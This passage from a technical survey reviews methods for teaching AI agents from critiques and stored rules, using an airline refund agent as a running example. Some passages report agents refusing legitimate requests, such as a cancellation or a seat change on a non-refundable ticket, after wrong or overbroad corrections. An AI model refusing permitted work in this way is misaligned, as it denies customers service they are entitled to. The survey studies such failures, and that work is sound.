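Agrawal and colleagues also object that the usual update treats each token separately. It adjusts a choice where the teacher and student disagree, but not the earlier choices that led to it. In a two-step problem they constructed, this update never changes the first decision and ends with an average reward of 1/3, while an update that accounts for later disagreement reaches 2/5. A critic who traces a failure to its source and puts the hint there would avoid some of this problem.

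Their remedy, DistIL, builds on DAgger, an older method in which an expert advises a learner on situations the learner has reached by itself. At each token, DistIL reduces

$$-\sum_v \pi_T(v \mid h, c, a_{<i}) \ln \pi_\theta(v \mid h, a_{<i})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. This is called the forward cross-entropy. It weights each option by the *teacher's* probability, whereas the usual loss weights it by the student's. For a small step of size $\eta$, each of the student's probabilities then moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the teacher's. If the teacher's average reward is higher by $\Delta$, the student's reward $J$ changes as follows:

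$$J_{\text{after}} = J_{\text{before}} + \eta\,\Delta + O(\eta^2)$$

The last term is negligible when the step is small enough, so a better teacher guarantees an improvement. The proof assumes that the student can represent a move toward the teacher and that the situations it encounters stay the same during the step. DistIL also makes a token less likely if it tends to lead to disagreement later, which addresses the objection about early decisions.

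With Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, DistIL scored 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for the earlier self-distillation method and 40.5% for GRPO, which trains only on rewards. On science questions, the three averaged 76.1%, 73.0% and 71.1%, respectively, after five hours of training. The earlier method therefore beat GRPO in both tests, despite having no guarantee.

These comparisons change both the loss and the treatment of early decisions, so they don't show which change helped. The older method's developers had also tried an update that accounts for later disagreement and found no measurable gain.

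## Keeping critiques as written rules for later tasks

Training on revisions, critiques or hints requires access to the model's weights, which an airline that rents its model from another company may not have. The airline can still edit the text that the agent reads. To keep a critique for later tasks, a person or a model summarizes the failure, rewrites the summary as a lesson that applies beyond that case, and stores it. The agent then sees the lesson in every later task, or a search program retrieves it when a new task looks similar. Employees can read, correct and delete such a rule, which they can't do with a lesson trained into the model's weights.

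Rewriting a critique as a rule is the hard part. "You did not check the fare rules for this ticket" describes one past event. A rule needs a trigger (a customer asks for a refund), an action (look up the fare rules), a scope (refunds but not seat changes) and any exceptions. The critique provides little more than the action, so whoever writes the rule has to add the rest. "Decline refunds on non-refundable tickets" fits the failure but omits the instruction to look up the fare rules. If the airline refunds every ticket when it cancels a flight, the rule is also wrong for customers on cancelled flights.

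A critic can make a critique easier to reuse as a rule by wording it generally from the start. *GRADUS* (2026) describes an airline agent that refused to cancel a reservation because the date of one flight had passed and it assumed the customer had flown. The feedback was to look up the flight's status before refusing on that ground, and not to infer the status from the date. On the next try, the agent found that the flight had been cancelled, which entitled the customer to cancel the reservation. The feedback mentions no reservation number or specific date, so it could be added to a rulebook unchanged.

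### Reflexion

Storing an agent's critiques of itself goes back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). An agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. Another model reads the score, the trajectory and any earlier notes, then writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent keeps the last one to three of these notes and reads them before it tries again.

In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text game, a simple program sent the agent back to the start if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. An agent built on GPT-3 that wrote notes completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials. An agent that only started over stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Its typical mistake was to act as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, and the notes eliminated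 almost all such cases.

Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the notes added anything to the raw record of the attempt. On questions with supporting passages, agents did 8 points better when they read a note along with their last trajectory than when they read the trajectory alone. The diagnosis therefore added something the agent had not extracted from the record by itself.

In Reflexion, the agent used each stored critique only when retrying the same task. A critique such as "The spatula is not in the first drawer" helps on a retry but not in a different kitchen. Reflexion showed that agents benefit from stored critiques, but writing rules that hold for new tasks is harder.

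### Following a rule and finding one

Prompt optimization aims at new tasks by revising the agent's standing instructions. TextGrad, a method from 2024, uses written criticism in place of the gradient, the calculation that determines how ordinary training adjusts each weight. For an agent with instructions $s$ and fixed weights $\theta$, one update is

$$\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s), \qquad g = D(\tau, R(\tau)), \qquad s' = U(s, g)$$

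The agent produces a trajectory $\tau$ with reward $R(\tau)$. A diagnosis step $D$ turns these into a critique $g$, and an update step $U$ uses the critique to write new instructions $s'$. GEPA (2025) repeats this over many rounds and keeps versions of the instructions that do well on different practice tasks.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, tested whether keeping critiques as written rules works for agents, which get feedback only after a series of actions. They first checked whether agents could follow a good rule at all. Their agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, played eight kinds of short text games from TextWorldExpress, including arithmetic, map reading and sorting. People wrote a rule of 15 to 38 words for each kind of game and labeled each rule with the game it was for. With these rules, the agents' success rate rose from 15.63% to 20.63%. It rose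 15 points in a coin-finding game and did not improve in three of the eight kinds, though 20 games per kind are too few to judge any one kind reliably.

Ray and Goyal then had the same 7B model read trajectories from practice games and write its own rules of up to 80 words, which they froze and tested on new games. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, compared with the original instructions. Each row comes from a separate experiment, so the table isn't a ranking.

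| Source of the rules | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | +5.00 | +1.88 to +9.38 |
| Step-by-step trajectories | −1.88 | −5.62 to +1.88 |
| Two actions compared from the same state | −1.25 | −3.75 to 0.00 |
| GEPA | +1.25 | −3.13 to +5.63 |

None of the generated rules reliably helped. Better evidence produced better rules, since those based on full trajectories beat those based on short summaries by 3.75 points, but this only brought the agents most of the way back to their original performance. The researchers also returned the game to a state from which the agent had failed, tried two different actions, and compared the outcomes, which should have made the fault especially clear. They found 19 differences, from which the model produced only seven valid rules. GEPA needed 642 practice games, and it helped one model but hurt the other.

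Ray and Goyal sorted 32 of the rules by hand to see what was wrong with them. The last column gives invented equivalents for the refund example.

| Kind of rule | Number | A refund rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and usable | 7 | Before any refund, look up the fare rules and decline if they forbid it |
| Too general to act on | 9 | Take care with refunds |
| Tied to one case | 5 | Decline refunds of $620 |
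| Wrong goal or cause | 9 | Pay refunds as vouchers |
| Malformed | 2 | Decline, whatever the customer asks |

One person sorted the rules and knew where each came from, so the counts are rough. One rule for the coin game was to take a coin whenever a door to the south was open, even if no coin was in sight.

Choosing among the rules was a separate problem, because a short trial can approve a harmful one. In the experiment with paired actions, a rule had to improve results on eight practice games before the agent could use it. A coin rule passed this test but cut success from 5 games in 20 to 1. The test also rejected an arithmetic rule that raised success from 1 game in 20 to 2, though that is a difference of only one game.

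These agents could follow a good rule but not reliably find one, probably because the model had to work out the fault from a score and a trajectory, which amounts to a bare rejection plus a record of the attempt. The length limit doesn't explain the failure, since the human rules would have fitted easily. Because no informed critic told the model what had gone wrong, the experiment doesn't show how well agents would do with rules based on accurate critiques. Larger models may also write better rules.

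Heldt (2026), in *Building the Harness Automatically*, found that a model's own practice can yield a useful text. An agent repeatedly wrote and tested programs to find the best setting of an unknown function in a few tries, then summarized what it had learned in 197 words. With that summary, Gemini Flash's shortfall from the best possible result shrank by 48%. Claude Sonnet, which had not done the practice, reduced its shortfall by 43% and 49% in two tests. The agent could compare each program's numerical result with the previous one, whereas an agent that loses a text game learns much less about why it lost.

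### Rule files that keep growing

Programmers keep rules for their coding agents in text files, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads when it starts work. A census cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular code repositories. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), recommends adding to the file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. Companies are also automating these updates. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes a Microsoft tool, still in preview, that proposes changes to an agent's instructions based on its work with real users.

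Adding a rule is easier than removing one. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the average file more than tripled its number of instructions over its lifetime. Two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so in wholesale rewrites, after which the files grew faster than before. (Growth isn't universal. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study in which most files of another type, .cursorrules, never changed after their creation.)

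Chakrabarti attributes the growth to forgotten reasons. Suppose the airline has two rules that both make the agent check the fare rules. Deleting either one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but deleting both brings the fault back. To be sure which of $n$ rules are needed, a developer might have to test all $2^n$ combinations, and for a typical file of 39 instructions that is about 550 billion. A developer who knows why someone added a rule can skip this search. In practice that knowledge fades quickly, and older rules are less likely to be deleted than new ones. If developers add $A$ rules with each update and a share $S_\infty$ of them is never removed individually, the file's size after $t$ updates is roughly

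$$A \, S_\infty \, t$$

Based on the data, 74.5% of added rules appear to last until the next wholesale rewrite, so a team that adds ten at a time keeps seven or eight of them until then.

In one experiment, recording why each instruction was added kept a prompt much shorter. A model maintained the prompt for 51 rounds, learning about hidden requirements only through noisy feedback on failures. The final prompt was 211% larger than the reference without these notes and 1.4% larger with them, and both versions met 44% of the requirements. In a shorter version of the experiment, notes from unrelated tasks also kept prompts small, so a short prompt doesn't prove that the notes were informative. The agent that did the tasks never saw the notes, so the reason in a critique can be worth keeping for the people who maintain the rules even if it does nothing for the agent.

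### Rules that outlive their failures

A rule can also become unnecessary when the airline switches to a better model. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded 118 failures by agents that maintained one person's private files over six weeks. The text of the rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. Limiting the length of the main rule file just moved rules into other files, and the total began to grow again after a manual cut of 32%.

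To find out which fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the files to their state before five of the failures and gave agents the original tasks, three times with the fix and three times without. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks. In three, it never repeated the failure, with or without the fix, but only one of the three properly tested a written rule. In the fourth, the fix was a program that blocked the agent from saving its work and listed the incorrect lines. Sonnet 5.5 left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without this program and in neither of the two completed runs with it. A written rule against overestimating how long tasks take made no difference to the older Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs either way.

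The numbers are very small and come from one user, but larger studies also favor automatic checks over written rules. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites one in which turning instructions into checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%, and another in which randomly chosen rules helped coding agents about as much as rules selected by people. The second result casts doubt on the idea that a rule works because of what it names. For the refund agent, an automatic check would be a refund tool that consults the fare rules itself. Checks can be too narrow, though. Each new check on the documentation stopped one kind of outdated statement, but a different kind appeared within nine days.

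Agents tend to obey a written rule even when it is out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the rule file contradicted the existing code, and Claude Code followed the file in 86.4% of its choices and OpenAI's Codex CLI in 93.9%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually still followed the file. *STALE* (2026) similarly found that models can recognize that a stored fact about a user is outdated and still fail to act on the new one. An airline that changes its fare rules would have to search the agent's lessons for any that assume the old rules. Deleting those lessons also has a drawback, as *Closing the Feedback Loop* points out, because old conditions can return. A rule about holiday refunds may look obsolete in March and be needed again in December.

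Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory rules. Such conflicts may have little effect in practice, at least for coding agents. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested this in 1,650 sessions and, according to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's summary, found that neither conflicting instructions nor file length had a statistically significant effect on how well agents followed instructions.

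### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Some agents limit the growth of their memory by merging new lessons into old ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that merging often destroys what made the lessons useful. They tested GPT-5.4 on 33 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a pattern from a few colored grids. It solved 58.5% on average without a memory, but only 38.5% after ten rounds of updating a memory built from those same puzzles.

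In a further test on such puzzles, the researchers restricted how the model could update its memory.

| What the model did with its lessons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons to include new ones | 43.2% |
| Added new lessons with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons without rewriting any | 64.0% |
| Added new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

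Rewriting did the most damage, but even the first version of a lesson lost some of what the original record contained. Zhang and colleagues found that models combined experiences that didn't belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew lessons that fitted only the examples they had seen. For example, a model might merge "look up the fare rules before a refund" with a lesson about seat changes into "look up the rules before any change", which the agent would then apply to changes it doesn't fit.

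Stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own memories. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without a memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, still better than without a memory. Many of these lessons came from correct solutions instead of critiques, which should have made them easier to get right.

Written rules seem to work better when the agent also keeps the failed trajectories they came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) presents WikiTrace, which links each lesson to its original run so that the agent can check the lesson against what happened. The linked lessons helped more and caused fewer new failures than the same lessons without links. A link would let the refund agent find out that its rule came from a non-refundable ticket.

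### Turning written feedback into weights on the spot

A new method avoids storing the lesson as text at all. In vSFT, short for verbally supervised fine-tuning, a supervisor model reads the agent's failed trajectories and writes feedback. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs weights for another network, then converts that feedback into a change to the agent's weights. The change is "low-rank", meaning that it is the product of two thin tables of numbers:

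$$W' = W + BA$$

A table of weights $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the hypernetwork needs to produce only 65,536 numbers.

In *vSFT*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this method with Reflexion, which leaves the feedback in the prompt, and with GRPO, which trains on rewards. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, vSFT's success rate was higher than Reflexion's by 13.9% on ALFWorld and 18.2% on WebShop, and higher than GRPO's by 8.7% and 4.8% respectively.

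The advantage over Reflexion suggests that a small model may make better use of feedback in its weights than in its prompt, which fits the earlier evidence that models often don't act on a correct critique. But as with the other training methods, a higher success rate doesn't show that the agent corrected the named fault. Written rules are also easier for the airline to check. An employee can see that "Decline refunds of $620" is a bad rule and delete it, but would have to test the agent on other customers' requests to find the same mistake in 65,536 numbers.

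## Whether a correction stays where it applies

Suppose the airline tells its agent "You did not check the fare rules", and the agent learns from this by any of the methods described so far. It now checks the rules before every refund and declines when they forbid one. But it also starts refusing seat changes on non-refundable tickets, which this airline allows. This is overgeneralization, in which a correction meant for some situations changes behavior in others.

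The critique correctly named the fault but left the scope of the correction open. Customers also ask for rebookings, seat changes, upgrades and name corrections, and the agent can't tell from the critique which of these need the same check. If any combination of the four could need it, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible scopes. If all 16 are equally likely, naming the fault leaves the agent with all 4 bits of its uncertainty about the scope, twice as much as it had about the fault after a bare rejection.

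Mistakes about scope also differ in cost. Looking up the fare rules before a seat change wastes one tool call, while refusing the seat change fails a customer. To catch either mistake, the airline would need to test the corrected agent on three kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | A refund for a $90 ticket | Look up the fare rules first |
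| Near scope | A new seat on a non-refundable ticket | The same as before the correction |
| Out of scope | Help with a lost bag | The same as before the correction |

The near-scope requests are the hardest, because they resemble the case that the agent got wrong.

### The first careful measurement

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, tested all three kinds of prompt. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. One was to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet. A request to write a queue in Python is in scope for this feedback. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near scope, since it mentions Python but doesn't ask for code. A question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope.

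For each test question, they compared the corrected model's answer with the original model's. The score $s$ is 1 if only the new answer follows the feedback, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both or neither do. Simple programs could check 14 of the pieces of feedback, such as those about length. GPT-4 judged the rest on a continuous scale from −1 to 1. The summary scores are

$$S_{\text{in}} = \text{mean of } s, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = \text{mean of } |s|, \qquad S_{\text{overall}} = \frac{S_{\text{in}} + (1 - S_{\text{out}})}{2}$$

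where $S_{\text{in}}$ covers the in-scope questions and $S_{\text{out}}$ covers the near-scope and out-of-scope ones together.

Suppose the Python feedback earns scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 on four in-scope questions, so $S_{\text{in}}$ is 0.75. On four questions where it doesn't apply, the scores are 1, 0, −1 and 0. These average to zero even though the model changed its behavior on two questions, so $S_{\text{out}}$ uses their absolute values, which average 0.5. The overall score is (0.75 + (1 − 0.5)) / 2, or 0.625. A model that ignored the feedback would score 0.5.

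| Method | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus examples of behavior to keep | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| Preference training without constraints | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
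| C3PO, the researchers' method | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt produced the most adherence where the feedback applied, but it also changed the model's responses a great deal where it didn't. This model overapplied the feedback even though the prompt included an instruction to use it only when relevant, and even though feedback like the Python example includes its own scope. Asking the model to reason about relevance first made it more cautious about using the feedback, whether or not it applied.

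Preference training without constraints scored below the 0.5 that a model would get for doing nothing. It trains the model to prefer a revised answer over its original one, and every training pair was in scope, so the model had no examples of where to stop. (Its two main scores aren't strictly comparable, because positive and negative changes can cancel in the first and not in the second.)

The out-of-scope score measures only changes in the behavior that the feedback was about. If the Python feedback had made the model ruder about history, the score would not have changed. The study also had no group that received a bare rejection, so it measures how far written feedback spreads but can't show whether "incorrect" would have spread further.

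### Training on the cases next door

C3PO, short for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization, did best overall because it trains on examples from both sides of the boundary:

1. GPT-4 reads the feedback and lists categories slightly broader than its topic.
2. In each category, GPT-4 writes questions to which the feedback applies and similar ones to which it doesn't. It then rereads the second group and rewrites any that fall within the scope after all.
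3. The researchers add unrelated questions from a public collection.
4. The model answers everything without the feedback, then revises only its in-scope answers to follow it.
5. Training makes the revised answers more likely than the originals on in-scope questions. On all other questions, it trains the model to keep giving its original answers.

The training loss has one term for each kind of question:

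$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

The first term is the preference training, direct preference optimization (DPO). The other two are ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly they preserve its behavior. Stephan and colleagues found that both weights had to be above zero. But raising $\lambda_2$ above 0.1 sharply reduced adherence where the feedback applied and did little more to stop the feedback from spreading. Making the model match all of its original token probabilities on out-of-scope questions also reduced adherence.

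For the refund agent, the near-scope examples would include requests for seat changes on non-refundable tickets, which it would handle exactly as before. Training only on corrected failures leaves out this evidence. However, someone has to know which requests the correction applies to. GPT-4 can guess where a rule about Python snippets applies, but it can't tell whether this airline wants a fare check before a rebooking. If it guessed wrong, step 5 would train the mistake into the agent. The test questions also came from the same categories as the training questions, so the results don't show how the model would handle a boundary that GPT-4 had overlooked.

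### Preferences that follow users around

Most of the newer measurements concern a user's stored preferences, which resemble corrections but don't start from a failure. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the profiles of ten invented users, each with five preferences, such as a humorous tone or bold formatting. The models then wrote to formal recipients, such as a tax official or a loan officer, on the users' behalf. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited which recipients. The table shows how often four of the models applied the preferences.

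| Model | Suitable preferences | Unsuitable preferences | Unsuitable, when told to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 21.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. In one example, a model explained a user's rental history to a tenant screening company from the perspective of a comedian. Every model could recall all of the preferences when asked, so forgetting didn't cause these errors. In the two model families tested with and without reasoning, reasoning made the models apply more preferences of both kinds.

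A general instruction to use only suitable preferences helped a lot. It lowered the four models' scores on suitable preferences by at most 3.8 points, a much better tradeoff than Mistral-7B's, although the two studies measure different things. Newer models have since replaced all four, but researchers still test for the problem, and *PairPref* (2026) describes several other benchmarks from this year that do so.

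*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to corrections, because its assistants had to learn from users' reactions. Four simulated users each spent 99 sessions with an assistant and complained when it did something they disliked. Each user had 14 kinds of preference, such as whether the assistant should ask before acting. In 18 cases, a user wanted one thing at work and another in personal life. The assistants ran on four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

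Assistants that kept notes in a text file chose the right behavior 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for assistants without a memory. But in the 18 split cases, where the user has different preferences in two halves of their life, the assistants with notes got both halves right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without a memory. They applied the preference from one half to the other 26.9% of the time.

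For example, one user asked during a personal session to handle one task at a time, and the assistant filed this under a general heading. When the user later corrected it at work, it recorded the correction as a minor exception. With three of the four models, it kept handling work tasks one at a time in every test. Lost context seems to explain much of the problem, because assistants that were told the right preference for the current situation chose correctly in 99.5% of the split cases. However, there were only 18 split cases, so chance could explain why the assistants with a memory did worse than those without one.

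### Corrections given to coding agents

Programmers often limit their corrections to one project or one task. A request not to add new dependencies should last if it covers the whole project, but not if it was made "for this refactor only". *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a programmer's corrections into written rules, each with a scope, conditions and exceptions. If the scope is unclear, the system doesn't activate the rule. Where it can, it also prepares an automatic check for each rule and tests the check on invented cases that follow the rule, break it or fall outside its scope.

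To test whether models can extract the scope, Zhou and colleagues wrote 192 instructions based on real corrections. The model had to decide whether each instruction should last, where it applied and what should trigger it. Gemma 4 31B got everything right for 175 of them, GPT-5.6 Luna for 173 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 160. In 24 cases the instruction left the trigger unclear, as "You did not check the fare rules" does, and the right response was to hold off. Gemma and Luna held off in all 24 cases, and Haiku in 18.

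Even a rule with a well-defined scope has to be matched to the right tasks, which becomes harder as rules accumulate. With 47 rules in the library, the system found 93.3% of the rules relevant to a task, and 84.8% of the rules it showed the agent were relevant. With 497 rules, it found 80.0% of the relevant rules, and only 70.2% of those it showed the agent were relevant.

The study doesn't show how often those extra rules changed the agent's behavior. TellOnce greatly reduced repeated mistakes. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a user's preferences in 39.2% of rounds with TellOnce, compared with 81.5% using the best competing memory system. But this measure counts only failures to follow a preference that applied, so an agent that followed every rule everywhere would get a perfect score. The agents' success at their tasks hardly changed, which is some evidence that the extra rules didn't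 do widespread damage.

### How a robot decides what a correction covers

A learner can also apply a correction too narrowly, the opposite of overgeneralizing. Someone who tells a robot "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" presumably wants it to keep coffee away from a phone as well. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee et al., 2026) describes FLEX, a system built at MIT and New York University to make this kind of inference from typed corrections.

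The robot scores a possible path $\tau$ with

$$R(\tau) = \theta^{\top}\Phi(\tau)$$

where $\Phi$ is a list of features, such as the distance to the laptop, and $\theta$ is the weight of each one. Demonstrations of good paths determine the weights, while corrections change the list. A language model, GPT-4o, edits the list in three steps:

1. **Add.** It decides whether the existing features already capture the correction. If they don't, it names a new one and writes code to measure it.
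2. **Generalize.** It works out the intention behind the correction, such as keeping liquids away from electronics, and broadens any feature that fits.
3. **Mask.** It considers each feature in turn and removes those that no longer matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

The person named only the laptop, so GPT-4o's common sense in the second and third steps determines how widely the correction applies. The robot keeps the edited list and uses it when the objects around it change.

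Lee and colleagues compared FLEX with a method that can only add features and with a single request to GPT-4o to rewrite the whole feature list. They scored the robot's behavior from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. In a simple grid world where the robot only had to broaden a feature, FLEX scored 0.91, the add-only method 0.59 and the single request 0.72. Where all three edits were needed, the scores were 0.99, 0.69 and 0.78. Over a series of five corrections to a simulated robot arm, FLEX kept doing well on earlier and later situations, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features piled up.

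Twelve people also tried the system in simulation and rated it better than the add-only method at avoiding unintended consequences. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The same can happen with company rules. An agent that broadened the refund critique to "any change to a ticket" would be making a reasonable guess that is wrong for this airline.

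### Side effects of critiques and rejections

A limited literature search found no study that corrects the same failures with critiques in one group and scalar rewards in another, then compares what else changed. The closest evidence in this report is indirect. A grammar model made more needless edits after a binary message than after a full critique. A coding model's performance on unrelated tasks dropped slightly less with self-distillation than with reward-only training.

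*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) provides a closer comparison, though it has no reward group. Qwen3-4B followed a short page of instructions while answering 180 reasoning questions, then rewrote the instructions. Before the rewrite, it saw either one question it had failed and the right answer, the name of a category in which it was weak, or no evidence at all. The experiment used two starting pages, a sound one and one with planted mistakes. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the number of rewrites in parentheses.

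| What the model saw | Sound instructions | Instructions with planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A failed question and its answer | −19.0 (27) | +5.4 (28) |
| The name of a weak category | −38.4 (6) | −1.2 (6) |
| No evidence | −35.4 (3) | −12.4 (4) |

The model originally answered 143 questions correctly with the sound instructions. Rewrites based on a failed question made 31% of those answers wrong. Rewrites based on a category name lowered the score by 38.4 points, or 69 questions, so they must have made at least 48% of the 143 answers wrong. More specific evidence was therefore associated with less damage, but two of the groups are tiny. A failed question with its answer also isn't a critique, because the model had to diagnose the fault itself.

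Much of the damage had little to do with the feedback. More than half of the broken answers failed because of their form, often after the model had rewritten a line that controlled the length and format of every answer. A second study by He prevented the model from editing that line, and Qwen3-4B's rewrites then broke only 5% to 7% of correct answers, though the two studies differ in other ways too. Restricting each rewrite to one part of the instructions was not reliably safer. It reduced the share of broken answers by 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B but raised it by 2.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 4.5 points for an agent that used tools.

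Other research either compares critiques with rewards or measures side effects, but not both. *FOSSIL* (2025) found that written feedback and scalar rewards worked about equally well for simulated agents that follow instructions in a visual environment, provided the agents learned to predict the written feedback. It tested how well the agents handled new tasks, but not whether they kept their old behavior.

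The training method can also cause side effects. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning from a pass-or-fail reward with supervised fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning made models lose much more of their earlier abilities. How much a model lost closely tracked how far training had moved its probabilities from the original ones. An experiment that fine-tuned one agent on revisions and trained another with rewards could therefore make critiques look harmful when fine-tuning caused the harm.

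Training with critiques does not prevent forgetting. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains agents with written evaluations of their actions. In every run, the model eventually lost the ability to follow the instructions the method relied on, and its score collapsed to zero. The researchers stopped training before that point and tried penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior.

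A fair comparison would use the same failed refunds and the same training method for both groups, changing only the feedback. It would have to count the seat changes each agent wrongly refused as well as the refunds it wrongly issued.

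## How vague, incomplete and mistaken critiques spread error

The calculation with four suspicions assumed that the critic always names the true fault. Suppose instead that the airline's critic names the true fault 90% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 3.3% of the time. The true fault is still A, not checking the fare rules, but the critic names C, refunding over $500 without approval.

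After a bare rejection, the agent gives each fault a probability of 0.25. To take in the critique, it multiplies each probability by the chance that the critic would name C if that fault were the true one, then divides by the total so that the four add up to 1. For A, the result is

$$P(A \mid \text{critic names } C) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.033}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.25 \times 0.033} \approx 0.03$$

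The last two rows of the table repeat this step for two later critiques that correctly name A.

| What the agent has just heard | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The fault was C (false) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The fault was A (true) | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| The fault was A (true) | 0.96 | <0.01 | 0.04 | <0.01 |

The false critique leaves the agent's belief in A far lower than the bare rejection did. The first true critique only ties A with C, because the critic has now named each once. A second true critique raises A to 0.96, but until then the agent may keep requesting unnecessary approvals and issuing refunds that the fare rules forbid.

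This critic still helps on average. A single critique raises the agent's belief in the true fault from 0.25 to 0.90 nine times in ten and lowers it to 0.03 one time in ten, for an average of 0.81. If the agent tries the named fault first and then the others, it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.5 after a bare rejection. The agent does worse than it would have without the critique only when the critic is wrong, in which case it makes two wrong guesses on average. The critiques would become worthless if the critic were right only 25% of the time, which is no better than chance.

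The agent recovers from the false critique only because it assigns some probability to the critic being wrong. If it treated the critic as infallible, the probability of A would fall to zero, and no later evidence could raise it. The calculation also assumes that the critic's mistakes are independent, but a critic who wrongly believes that this airline requires approval will name C again. A second false critique lowers the probability of A to about 0.001.

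A vague critique such as "Take more care with refunds" can't mislead the agent this badly, since it raises A to 0.33 and leaves the agent to guess. An incomplete critique can mislead the agent even if everything in it is true. If A and C were both faults and the critic mentioned only A, an agent that expects one fault per attempt would conclude that it may issue large refunds without approval.

### How many complaints should change a rule

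*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, by Dasgupta and Sabato, gives a theory of learning from a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes. The learner sorts cases into *m* hidden groups and adds the feature the teacher names to its rules. But the teacher may give a wrong label or a misleading feature on up to *k* exceptional cases. In at most *s* of these, the teacher blames the same feature for the failure of the same rule.

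The learner counts how often the teacher has named each feature against each rule, and changes the rule only when a count exceeds *s*. At least one of those complaints must then be genuine. A rule that started from an exception is a separate problem, since the learner has no earlier complaints to compare it with. The learner deletes such a rule later, once it has more than *m* conditions or has drawn too many scattered complaints, which never happens to a sound rule. The number of mistakes is then at most

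$$(m+k)\big((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\big)$$

With ten groups and no exceptions, the limit is 110 mistakes. With five exceptions, it is 375 if the feedback names a different feature each time and 915 if it names the same one. Repeatedly naming the same wrong feature therefore raises the limit far more than naming different ones. The number of available features doesn't affect the limit, but it would if the learner fitted its rules to every exception. With 20 features, fitting the same five exceptions could require 110 groups instead of ten, and the original limit of *m*² would then be 12,100. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, later improved the method so that the limit grows in proportion to the number of exceptions rather than its square.

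If the critic might falsely blame the price once, the refund agent should therefore wait for a second complaint before it treats the price as relevant. But it would then also wait for a second complaint about the fare rules, and might give away another $620 in the meantime.

### False corrections that undo good work

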